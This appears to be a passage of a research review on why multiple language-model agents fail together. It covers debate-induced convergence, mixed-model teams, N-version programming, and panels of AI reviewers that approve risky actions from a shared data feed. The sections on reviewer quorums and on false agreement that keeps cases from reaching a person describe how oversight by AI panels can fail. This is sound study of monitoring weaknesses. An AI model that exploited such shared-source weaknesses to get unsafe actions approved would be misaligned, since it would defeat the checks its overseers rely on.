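| Groups unanimous after 12 rounds, questions with initial disagreement | 94% to 99% | 35% to 37% |

The first comparison is more dramatic, but it covers only questions the agents initially disagreed on, where they had the most independence to lose. It also rests on few questions, about 45 for the rate of unanimous wrong answers. Across all questions, the agents were already highly correlated without talking, and debate increased the correlation. The effect is hard to dismiss because it appeared in all three models.

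However, all three agents in each debate were copies of the same model and differed only through the randomness with which a model picks its words, so the debates had no model diversity to remove. The experiment shows that conversation can make agents' errors almost identical when the agents have the same weights, but it cannot show that the same happens to agents with different weights.

The rise in correlation did not make the groups less accurate. In two models, debate was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and the gain in the third was too small to distinguish from zero. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection. In Qwen, the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer rose from 6.6% to 9.8%. The majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions after the debates, so about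 nine in ten of the group's wrong decisions were unanimous.

The size of the effect depended on the subject. In Qwen, debate raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs but hardly at all on direct requests for harmful help, because the agents already agreed on those.

Keeping agents apart also has a drawback, because conversation can improve a team's answers even when it makes the agents less independent. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), three copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions. Some debates turned a correct majority into a wrong one, and others did the reverse. Both kinds of change occurred in all eleven tests that used reasoning models, and copies that revised their answers privately ended with fewer correct answers than copies that debated.

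### Debates between different models

Only tests on mixed teams can show that conversation destroys model diversity. The most direct test comes from Ann and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash eleven optimisation tasks, each with a program that scores solutions. They attribute the mixed record of multi-agent systems to an "interaction tax", a loss that occurs when agents read each other's full solutions and abandon the differences that made the team useful.

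The effect of interaction is the team's score after interacting minus the score of the same agents working separately. Scores run from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known solution. The averages below cover eight tasks.

| Way of working | Same-model teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Critique loop: one agent reviews a solution and another rewrites it | +0.044 | −0.035 |
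| Debate: two agents exchange critiques, then a further call merges their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Planning: one agent divides up the work and another assembles the parts | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Separate proposals: agents never see each other's solutions, and a further call merges them | +0.012 | +0.016 |

In the first three arrangements, interaction helped same-model teams and hurt mixed ones. Mixed teams gained only when the proposers never saw each other's work, and that gain was tiny. We would expect this pattern if reading a full solution destroys useful differences.

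This evidence is weaker than it looks. A mixed team working separately can pick the best of three different solutions, so interaction can lower its score more than a same-model team's. The averages also depend heavily on the Erdős problem. Without it, the critique loop has close to zero effect on both kinds of team, and most of the gap between them in the chain disappears. The gap remains in debate, where the effect is about −0.01 for same-model teams and −0.11 for mixed ones, but each figure comes from only five runs per task.

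The benefit of mixing different models also depends on the Erdős problem. In a controlled comparison on three tasks, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than same-model teams. When Ann and colleagues left out the Erdős problem, the advantage shrank to 0.014, with a confidence interval that included zero. GPT-4o gave the same constant function on every run of that problem, and that function happened to score better than most of what the other two models produced. The mixed teams did well there because they included GPT-4o, so their advantage reflects only a limited form of diversity.

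Ann and colleagues report that the mean distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it. Their appendix shows that both numbers come from the arrangement in which agents made separate proposals, before and after those proposals were merged. These agents never read each other's work, so the fall came from another model call combining their solutions. In debate, where the agents did interact, the distance was 0.312, almost the same as before. Repeated attempts by a single model were also 0.312 apart. By this measure, three different models were no more diverse than one, and debate did not bring them closer.

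A second set of distances fits the interaction tax better. On a task about sets of numbers, the solution in a mixed debate changed by 0.956 between the first and second steps but by only 0.479 between the second and third, after the agents had seen full solutions. In same-model debates, the change barely shrank, from 0.950 to 0.891. The mixed teams also scored worse at the third step than at the second. But these distances compare consecutive steps of a run, so a smaller change could mean that the agents had copied each other or just that they had stopped looking for something new.

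The effect of interaction also depends on what kind of mistake the agents have to find. In the Knapsack task, they choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Mixed debates produced a valid solution in 10 out of 10 runs, compared with 2 out of 10 for same-model debates. In the 3AP-Free task, they look for a large set of numbers with no three evenly spaced. Mixed debates never produced a valid set, while same-model debates did so in 6 out of 10 runs. Ann and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily see that a knapsack is too heavy and say which item to remove, but has to search a long list to find three evenly spaced numbers. If they are right, conversation between different models helps when one can point to a specific fault in the other's work. That would be an important exception, but ten runs on each of two tasks can't establish it, and newer models have since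 replaced all three that were tested.

Results from smaller open-weight models are also mixed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) paired Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B and with Ministral-3-8B. The mixed teams conformed to their peers about as often as same-model teams did, and in six of eight comparisons they were less accurate than a team of only the better model. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Llama and Qwen together scored 33.7% after debate, while copies of Qwen scored 58.8%. The mixed team had a similar shortfall when its agents revised alone, so conversation cannot fully explain the gap. Adding a weaker model lowers a team's average whether or not the agents talk. But on the same problems, Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0%, higher than teams of only Llama (39.3%) or only Ministral (20.7%).

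*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) studies debates between different models and separately measures the gain when agents correct their peers' mistakes and the loss when they talk their peers out of right answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, the gain was 6.67 percentage points and the loss was 5.17. The net gain of 1.5 points hides much of the influence the agents had on each other.

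### Group structure, size and density of links

Chen and colleagues argue that convergence comes mainly from how a group is organised, not from the models in it. They analysed more than 10,000 research proposals, most of them written by groups of agents that all ran DeepSeek-V3. For each way of organising a group, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, and each discussion produced one proposal. They used the Vendi score to calculate the effective number of different ideas among the proposals.

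The proposals came from separate discussions, so a low score on this measure means that different groups kept arriving at the same ideas. It does not measure joint failure or show that the members of one group came to think alike. Within single discussions, the agents' contributions spread out somewhat as the rounds went by. The similarity between groups would matter to a developer who runs several teams in parallel and hopes that they will not all make the same mistake.

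The roles assigned to agents clearly affect how varied a group's proposals are. Groups in which every agent played a first-year doctoral student produced the most varied proposals, with a score of 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied, with 4.65. Chen and colleagues attribute this to authority, but authority doesn't explain the whole pattern. Groups with an explicit leader had the second-highest score, 6.93, and when all agents took part as equals, those playing senior researchers produced slightly more variety than those playing juniors.

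The results on group size are also less negative than Chen and colleagues suggest. They report that diversity per agent fell by more than half as groups grew from three members to seven. But the number of proposals stayed at 50 per topic, so dividing by the number of agents would lower the figure even if larger groups produced equally varied work. Without this division, the score rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32.

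Dense links should speed up convergence because each agent reads more of what the others write. Chen and colleagues recommend an opening round in which agents write without seeing each other's work, and in one of their experiments this produced more varied contributions at the start. In their most controlled comparison, however, discussions between agents playing senior researchers scored lower with a blind opening round (2.67) than when everyone saw everything (3.13), and this was true on all 20 topics. When agents played students, the two arrangements scored about the same.

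When Chen and colleagues gave each agent in a group a different model (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4), the proposals became more varied. Student groups scored 3.40 for variety, compared with about 2.75 when the same groups ran only DeepSeek-V3, and they scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, student groups showed no gain, but expert groups showed a large one. So at least some of the benefit of using different models remained after discussion. The comparison doesn't show how much was lost, since both scores come from agents that talked to each other.

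### When convergence does harm

Agents can converge almost completely without their answers getting better or worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, a type of problem named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that an estimate was ten times too high or too low. They then split each error into three parts:

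error = the model's overall bias + its average error on this question + the remainder for this answer

When several copies of a model answer the same question, averaging their estimates can cancel only the part of the error that differs between copies. The other two parts are the same for every copy and remain in the average. In the typical model, the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance, which left little for averaging to remove. Teams of thirty copies had only 1.7% less error than a single agent.

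Debate then removed most of the disagreement. In teams of five, the spread of the middle half of the estimates fell by 93% over three rounds, from 0.211 to 0.014, although a few outlying estimates remained. The part of the error specific to each question did not change. The total error was 2.281 for one agent, 2.251 for the average of five, and 2.233 after the five debated.

A second set of runs included a reflection control, in which agents revised their estimates alone. The spread of estimates fell from 0.221 to 0.048 when agents saw their peers' estimates, but rose to 0.427 in the control. Accuracy improved by about the same small amount in both conditions. The conversation therefore caused the convergence, while the slight gain in accuracy probably came from having another attempt.

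Convergence is not always bad. The agents in these debates lost differences that were mostly noise, which averaging their first answers would have removed anyway. A team that averages its members' estimates therefore loses almost nothing when they converge in this way.

The same convergence can harm a team that uses its members differently. If models review cases and their disagreement sends a case to a person, convergence can produce false agreement that keeps the case from reaching anyone. The debates that Batra and colleagues ran would be dangerous in such a system, even though they made the majority answer slightly more accurate. A backup model is also less useful if it has read and accepted the first model's reasoning.

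Convergence also does harm when one agent has the right answer and the others do not. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* includes a test in which copies of one model received different instructions and worked with different amounts of randomness. This raised the share of hard mathematics problems initially solved by at least one copy from 67.8% to 70.0%. But the extra right answers help only if the team recognises them and keeps them through the discussion. In Fermi estimation, the copies seldom had a right answer to lose, because they tended to be wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

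Teams of different models have more independence to lose, because their errors are less alike. Before any debate, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the average of their own same-model teams, although the mixture was no better than the best of the five. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell whether debate would preserve that gain, because their software misread some estimates written in scientific notation. As a result, in 32.6% of the mixed teams an agent saw a number that its peer had not written. Across all the mixed teams, the error rose by 0.088 during the debate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič left out the affected teams, the rise was 0.012, with a confidence interval from −0.065 to 0.092. They therefore draw no conclusion about debate between different models, and say that a definitive test would require running the discussions again.

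## The view that common causes matter more than conversation

Agents can fail together without communicating. A question may be so hard that almost every model gets it wrong, or several agents may read the same out-of-date document. On this view, such common causes produce most joint failures, so most would still occur if the agents couldn't talk to each other.

This view, like the view that independence belongs to the models, implies that models will fail together even on a first pass. But it attributes much of the overlap in their failures to the questions and the material, which stay the same when a developer swaps one model for another. The idea is older than language models, and the best-known evidence for it comes from software written by people.

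### Separately written programs

N-version programming is meant to make critical software more reliable by having several programmers or teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and the control system disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a set amount. Predictions of how much such schemes would help usually assumed that the versions fail independently.

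Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

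Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of those values. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. The common faults turned up at both universities, so sharing a university doesn't explain the overlap.

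*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that seemingly unrelated faults, in quite different parts of the programs, also sometimes caused failures on the same inputs. Critics of the experiment argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. A later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and a process close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent.

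Voting still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average three-program system failed on 0.004%. Knight and Leveson concluded only that assuming independence can make such systems look more reliable than they are.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

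P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the rate of joint failure would equal the square of the average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than chance. Suppose that 40% of programs fail on each input in one half of the inputs, and 60% fail on each input in the other half. The average failure rate is 50%, so independence predicts joint failure on 25% of inputs, but the actual rate is (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 26%. With failure rates of 10% and 90% instead, it is 41%. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

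Small variations in difficulty between inputs can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails once in 5,000 runs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion runs, but with the variation in difficulty it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate. On inputs where more than half of the programs fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and the same would be true of a panel of language models on questions that most models get wrong.

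The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. If they come from two populations that find different inputs hard, the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

This covariance can be small or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one population are easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, shows that using different development methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. The same reasoning supports combining different models, provided they find different inputs hard.

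### Programs written by language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of the experiment in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. The models worked separately, so conversation could not have caused any overlap in their failures.

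The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks, then counted how many tests each remaining pair both failed and compared this with the number expected if they failed independently. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and the figure rose to 71.8% on tests of unusual or extreme inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap by calculating how much of the improvement expected from independent failures majority voting actually achieved. With programs from different models, the share was 0.43 for votes of three and 0.44 for votes of five. With programs from a single model, it was 0.27 and 0.24. Using different models therefore helps, but more than half of the potential benefit is still missing. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five programs. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.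 Even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-OSS alone.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same flaw, even though they failed in 16 different patterns and so looked diverse. These programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on where the values were in the grid.

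The number expected by chance assumes that all tests of a given kind are equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that varying difficulty alone can raise the overlap above that number. Separating ordinary tests from extreme ones only partly solves this. The excess may come from hard tests that almost any programmer would fail, or from mistakes that these models are especially prone to make. Either would explain why voting helped so little, but choosing other models would only remove mistakes of the second kind. The study left out the largest models of its time, and its stronger models had more distinctive failures than its weaker ones.

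### Splitting the overlap

In principle, one can measure how much of the overlap a particular common cause creates. He and Yu (2026) do this in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* with a standard identity from probability theory.

Suppose that agents A and B rely on a common cause Z, such as a data feed that is either right or wrong. When Z is in state z, the agents fail with probabilities p_A(z) and p_B(z). They both fail with probability p_A(z)p_B(z) + c(z), where c(z) is any overlap beyond chance within that state. Averaging over the states gives the overall rate of joint failure:

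p_AB = average of p_A(Z)p_B(Z) + average of c(Z)

Subtracting the product of the two overall failure rates, p_A p_B, leaves the covariance between the agents' failures:

covariance = average of c(Z) + covariance of p_A(Z) and p_B(Z)

The average of c(Z) is the overlap that remains when the state of the feed is held fixed. The rest of the overlap arises because a wrong feed makes both agents more likely to fail. Eckhardt and Lee's formula is the special case in which Z is the input and c is always zero.

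In the following made-up example, the feed is wrong for one decision in ten. Without conversation, the two agents fail independently of each other, both when the feed is right and when it is wrong. Conversation doesn't change how often each agent fails, but it makes them fail together more often.

| | Feed right (90% of decisions) | Feed wrong (10% of decisions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
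| Both fail, no conversation | 0.25% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Both fail, with conversation | 3% | 74% | 10.1% |

If the agents failed independently overall, both would fail on 1.6% of decisions (0.125²). The feed adds 5.1 percentage points, and conversation adds another 3.5. Phi is 0.46 without conversation and 0.78 with it. In this example, the common cause matters more than conversation, but a team that ignored conversation would miss about two-fifths of the excess joint failures.

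Real systems are harder to divide up like this. If A reads the wrong feed and passes the error to B in a message, removing either the feed or the conversation would prevent the joint failure. The answer also depends on which causes the analyst holds fixed, since any overlap due to an unrecorded cause is counted in c.

The debates that Batra and colleagues ran allow a rough comparison of common causes and conversation. When copies of a model revised their answers alone, their errors were about half to three-quarters as correlated as when they debated. The copies shared weights as well as questions, so these figures can't show how much the questions alone contributed. They also show that conversation can add a lot to the correlation.

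### Five reviewers and one data feed

He and Yu focus mainly on agents that approve risky actions, such as deleting a database. A system may require approval from three of five reviewers before it acts. If all five consult the same monitoring feed and the feed is wrong, their approvals all rest on the same faulty evidence.

Their measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of root faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve the action. A root fault is an original error, such as a corrupted database, rather than a later copy or summary of it. It reaches a reviewer if a path leads from the error to something the reviewer reads. Each reviewer can also make a private mistake, which counts as a root fault that reaches only that reviewer.

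With five reviewers and three approvals required, the cut depends on how many of them use the same feed:

| Reviewers who use the same feed | Faults needed to reach three reviewers | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | The feed | 1 |
| Two | The feed and one private fault | 2 |
| None | Three private faults | 3 |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the cut if the number of required approvals stays the same. Suppose that an action needs three approvals, the first five reviewers all use one feed, and a developer adds four more who each have a separate source. Even if all four newcomers reject the action, three of the original five can still authorize it, so the cut is still 1. If the developer also raises the requirement to six approvals, the five reviewers who share the feed are no longer enough, and the cut rises to 2. Giving the original reviewers separate sources would also raise the cut.

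Replacing the reviewers with different models doesn't help if they keep using the same source. In He and Yu's analysis, three different models with one source have a cut of 1 when two approvals are required, while three copies of one model with separate sources have a cut of 2. But the cut depends on which faults are counted, and this comparison leaves out faults in the model itself. A flaw in the model's weights would affect all three copies, so counting it lowers their cut to 1 as well.

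The cut measures possible exposure, not the probability of error. A reviewer may notice that the feed is wrong and reject the action anyway. Sources also differ in quality. One shared feed that is wrong for 0.1% of decisions has a lower cut than three separate feeds that are each wrong for 20%, but it is less likely to mislead all the reviewers at once. If the three feeds' errors are independent, all three will be wrong together for 0.8% of decisions.

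He and Yu's numerical results come from simulated reviewers, not language models. When two of three reviewers had to approve an action and their shared evidence was faulty, unsafe actions went through 97.3% of the time if the reviewers represented one model and 96.8% if they represented different ones. With separate sources, the rate was 6.7%. Each simulated reviewer accepts bad evidence with a fixed probability, so the simulation could not have shown one model catching an error that another misses. He and Yu present the simulation as a check on their software, and they have prepared 120 tasks that others can use to test real models.

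### How much of the overlap is difficulty

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a study published by the website Future Shock, tries to separate question difficulty from other reasons models fail together. It begins with existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA, a measure of chance-adjusted agreement that Goel and colleagues introduced, was 0.498, which suggests that the models fail together far more than their accuracy explains.

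Zinner then adjusted for difficulty with a standard model from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Subtracting this probability from the actual result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) leaves a remainder. If something other than ability and difficulty links two models, their remainders should be correlated. The median correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero.

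This strongly supports the idea that hard questions explain most joint failure in separate tests. But the two figures measure different things, so the drop from 0.498 to −0.018 doesn't show exactly what percentage of the overlap difficulty accounts for. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions for Zinner to compare them.

Calling the overlap difficulty also has a deeper problem, because Zinner estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If nearly all of them learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the adjustment would treat a question about it as hard, even if a person with a textbook would find it easy. The method can show that particular pairs have few special links, but not whether the questions are hard in themselves or the models have a common blind spot. A backup model is no more useful in one case than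 in the other.

A further test used 1,500 new questions and ten endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. It did find a small link between models from different families, with a remaining dependence of 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.093). This result fits Tieman and Markou's finding that some pairs share more wrong answers than the two models' general habits would predict.

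Zinner also grouped models that failed on similar questions. These groups matched the models' developers about as well as chance, scoring 0.012 in the large set and −0.071 in the smaller one, where 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. So although a shared developer does make models' errors somewhat more alike, the number of developers is a poor estimate of the number of independent models.

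### Giving every model the same error

Difficulty is one common cause of failure, and errors in shared material are another. To test the effect of shared errors, researchers can give every model the same error in one condition and separately chosen errors in another. If shared material matters, the models should fail together more often when the error is the same.

Zinner's experiments on common causes were mostly inconclusive. Shared wrong evidence had a modest effect in an older panel of nine endpoints, but the data fell short of the planned standard. In a newer panel of six endpoints and 100 questions, the confidence intervals were consistent with no effect. Tests with a shared misleading instruction were also inconclusive.

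Two separate tests contradicted Zinner's prediction that giving endpoints different sources of evidence would make their failures less alike than replacing an endpoint would. Replacing an endpoint changes the provider and settings as well as the model, so the tests don't show that model diversity alone was better. Still, they are a reason for caution about He and Yu's result with simulated reviewers, where separate sources accounted for almost all the difference.

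By contrast, instructions with severely conflicting meanings made joint failure 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). This was a deliberate stress test, so it does not show how often agents meet such conflicts in ordinary work.

In a follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) ran a larger and simpler comparison. Eight endpoints received tasks in arithmetic, constraint solving, data extraction and software tool use, each with an inserted error. In one condition, all eight received the same version of the error. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same set, so some could still match by chance. To succeed, an endpoint had to flag the error, locate it, correct it in a required format and complete the task.

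| 1,677 tasks | Separately drawn errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of eight fail | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight fail | 4.59% (77 tasks) | 6.98% (117 tasks) |

The average failure rate barely changed, and the interval for the difference included zero. But the number of tasks on which all eight failed rose by about half. A developer who looked only at average performance would miss that it had become more common for none of the eight to make the repair. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain the rise, because both conditions used the same tasks and drew errors from the same set.

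Task difficulty does seem to explain much of the overlap that existed without a shared error. If the eight endpoints had failed independently, with an average failure rate of 59.23%, all eight would have failed on at most 1.5% of tasks (0.5923⁸). They all failed on 4.59% even when their errors were drawn separately. In this test, giving every endpoint the same error added somewhat less overlap than was already present.

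The study did not meet its own rule for a confirmed result. Zinner had planned to weight each type of task equally but weighted each individual task equally instead. The team also skipped a check that it should have made before collecting the data, and the study would have failed that check. Zinner chose the comparisons in the table after the main analysis, which measured how strongly failures were concentrated on the same tasks. In that analysis, unsuccessful repairs were 12.9% more concentrated when the error was the same. For undetected errors and wrong final answers, the intervals included no change. Endpoints that missed the strict repair format could still have given the right answer, so some of the extra joint failures may have mattered little in practice.

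### Shared settings and earlier mistakes

The way researchers or developers run a model can also link its errors. A model picks its words partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small models answer the same set of multiple-choice questions many times. The models tended to get certain questions right or wrong together when all the questions in a run had the same seed, but Ali detected no such tendency when each answer had its own seed. With a shared seed, a random number that favoured "B" at a given step would favour it for every question whose answer came at that step.

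Shared example questions in the prompt had a similar effect. Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but its runs still agreed more when they had an example in common. These links are between one model's answers to different questions, not between different models' answers to the same question. They show that the setup can create an overlap that looks like a shared gap in knowledge. Agents that start from the same template could acquire similar links, though Ali did not test this.

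An agent's context can also contain earlier mistakes, its own or someone else's. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested the effect of such mistakes by inserting wrong answers into a conversation and asking the question again. On spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answers appeared to be their own, and by 39% when a user suggested them.

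In a test of seven small open-weight models on graduate-level science questions, the researchers picked one of the three wrong options at random and inserted it ten times. Depending on the model, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers that followed repeated the inserted one, compared with 45% to 87% when it was inserted only twice. How well a model did on a question in a fresh context was only weakly related to how well it did after seeing the mistakes. This makes it hard to predict working agents' failures from first-pass tests.

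Nam and colleagues tested each model alone and did not measure joint failure. But if two agents inherit the same project notes and both repeat a mistake in them, they will give the same wrong answer without communicating. Today's strongest models may be less prone to this. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared. One of these was the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged, which is similar to repeating an inserted mistake.

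## The view that deployment can keep agents apart

Deployed agents have different tasks, files and memories, and sometimes different models. On this view, those differences help make their failures less correlated. Conversation reduces the agents' independence only to the extent that it overrides these differences, and developers can partly control how much it does.

The case for this view starts from the observation that Claude agents working in groups can make similar choices, which seems to count against it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 Claude agents running the same model began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half chose either a program that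 draws scenes by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Anthropic says that agents with the same model, surrounding software and context act alike because agents differ only in those three things. By the same reasoning, agents that differ in all three should act less alike. The researchers expect more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models, but still less than among people facing the same situation. This is a forecast, because each group in these experiments ran a single model.

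### Agents that do different work

In one of the experiments, agents running the same model became less alike. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and a shared forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities. Other agents, which searched assigned parts of the code without communicating, found 21, using about a quarter as much text. The agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability.

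The two methods had 12 vulnerabilities in common, which is more than half of the 21 that the separate agents found. Anthropic considers this overlap small and calls the methods largely complementary. But about half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside the directories that the separate agents had been told to search, so much of the difference comes from where the agents looked.

Agents can also specialise without failing independently. To measure independence, the researchers would have had to give two specialists the same code and see whether both missed the same flaw. When agents divide up the work, often only one examines each item, so there is no second check.

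Agents can also become more different from one another without a common goal. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Two used Claude, two Gemini, one GPT and one Gemma. Each had its own memory and rewrote the files describing its identity. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, while another wrote essays. The researchers measured how clearly the agents' texts fell into separate clusters by content. The separation in texts the agents wrote on their own initiative rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. It stayed near zero throughout in their conversations.

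The models were different from the start but the separation came later, so the agents' histories probably contributed to it. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers kept changing the system while it ran. The conversation result is also hard to interpret because agents discussing the same subject will write similar texts even if they disagree.

On a much larger scale, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over two million registered accounts. Each time an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared the agent's previous 20 posts with its next 20. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones. Agents also didn't drift towards the platform's average content or write more like their own most popular posts.

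This is good evidence that contact alone doesn't necessarily make agents alike. But commenting on a stranger's post is a weaker form of contact than working on a joint answer, and we can learn little about agents' mistakes from the subjects they write about. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* found that, in 98 of 108 comparisons, agents in controlled group discussions ended with less varied positions than the same agents working alone, although the solo agents had already lost 44% of their variance on average.

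### Different facts, same wrong answer

Giving agents different information helps little if the information never affects the group's decision. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Anthropic ran such tasks with groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted.

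A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups running Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from tossing one coin for the whole group.

These agents had different contexts, yet most groups settled on the wrong option because of the facts they had in common. Anthropic says its results match research on people, in which group members either never mention their private facts or don't press them once the group seems to agree. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can overcome much of this problem.

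### Agents that yield but keep their premise

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have changed less than its answer suggests. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Each model answered alone, then read three scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and answered again.

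As the model began its second answer, the researchers examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state makes it likely to produce. They measured how often the unspoken middle step (Spain) ranked in the top 100 of the model's vocabulary, which has at least 128,000 entries. They subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity, so a score of 0 means no sign of the original premise beyond chance.

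The premise might have persisted only because the model could see its own first answer, so in a second version the researchers replaced that answer with a note saying that the model had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score after giving in, visible | Premise score after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
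| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original premise while stating the majority's answer, so they must have worked out the premise again from the question. Seeing their own earlier answer also had a large effect on how often the models yielded. It helped three of them hold firm, most of all the smaller Qwen model, but made Llama yield more often.

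Ni and Zou then strengthened the signal for the original premise inside agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 8% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated entity instead. In the larger Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the original premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

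Ni and Zou point out that a model may represent a premise without believing it. The representation also doesn't help a developer who relies on the agent's output, since a backup model that represents Spain but answers "Rome" has still failed. In the first round of unscripted debates, a vote based on internal answers was no more accurate than a vote based on stated ones in any of the four models.

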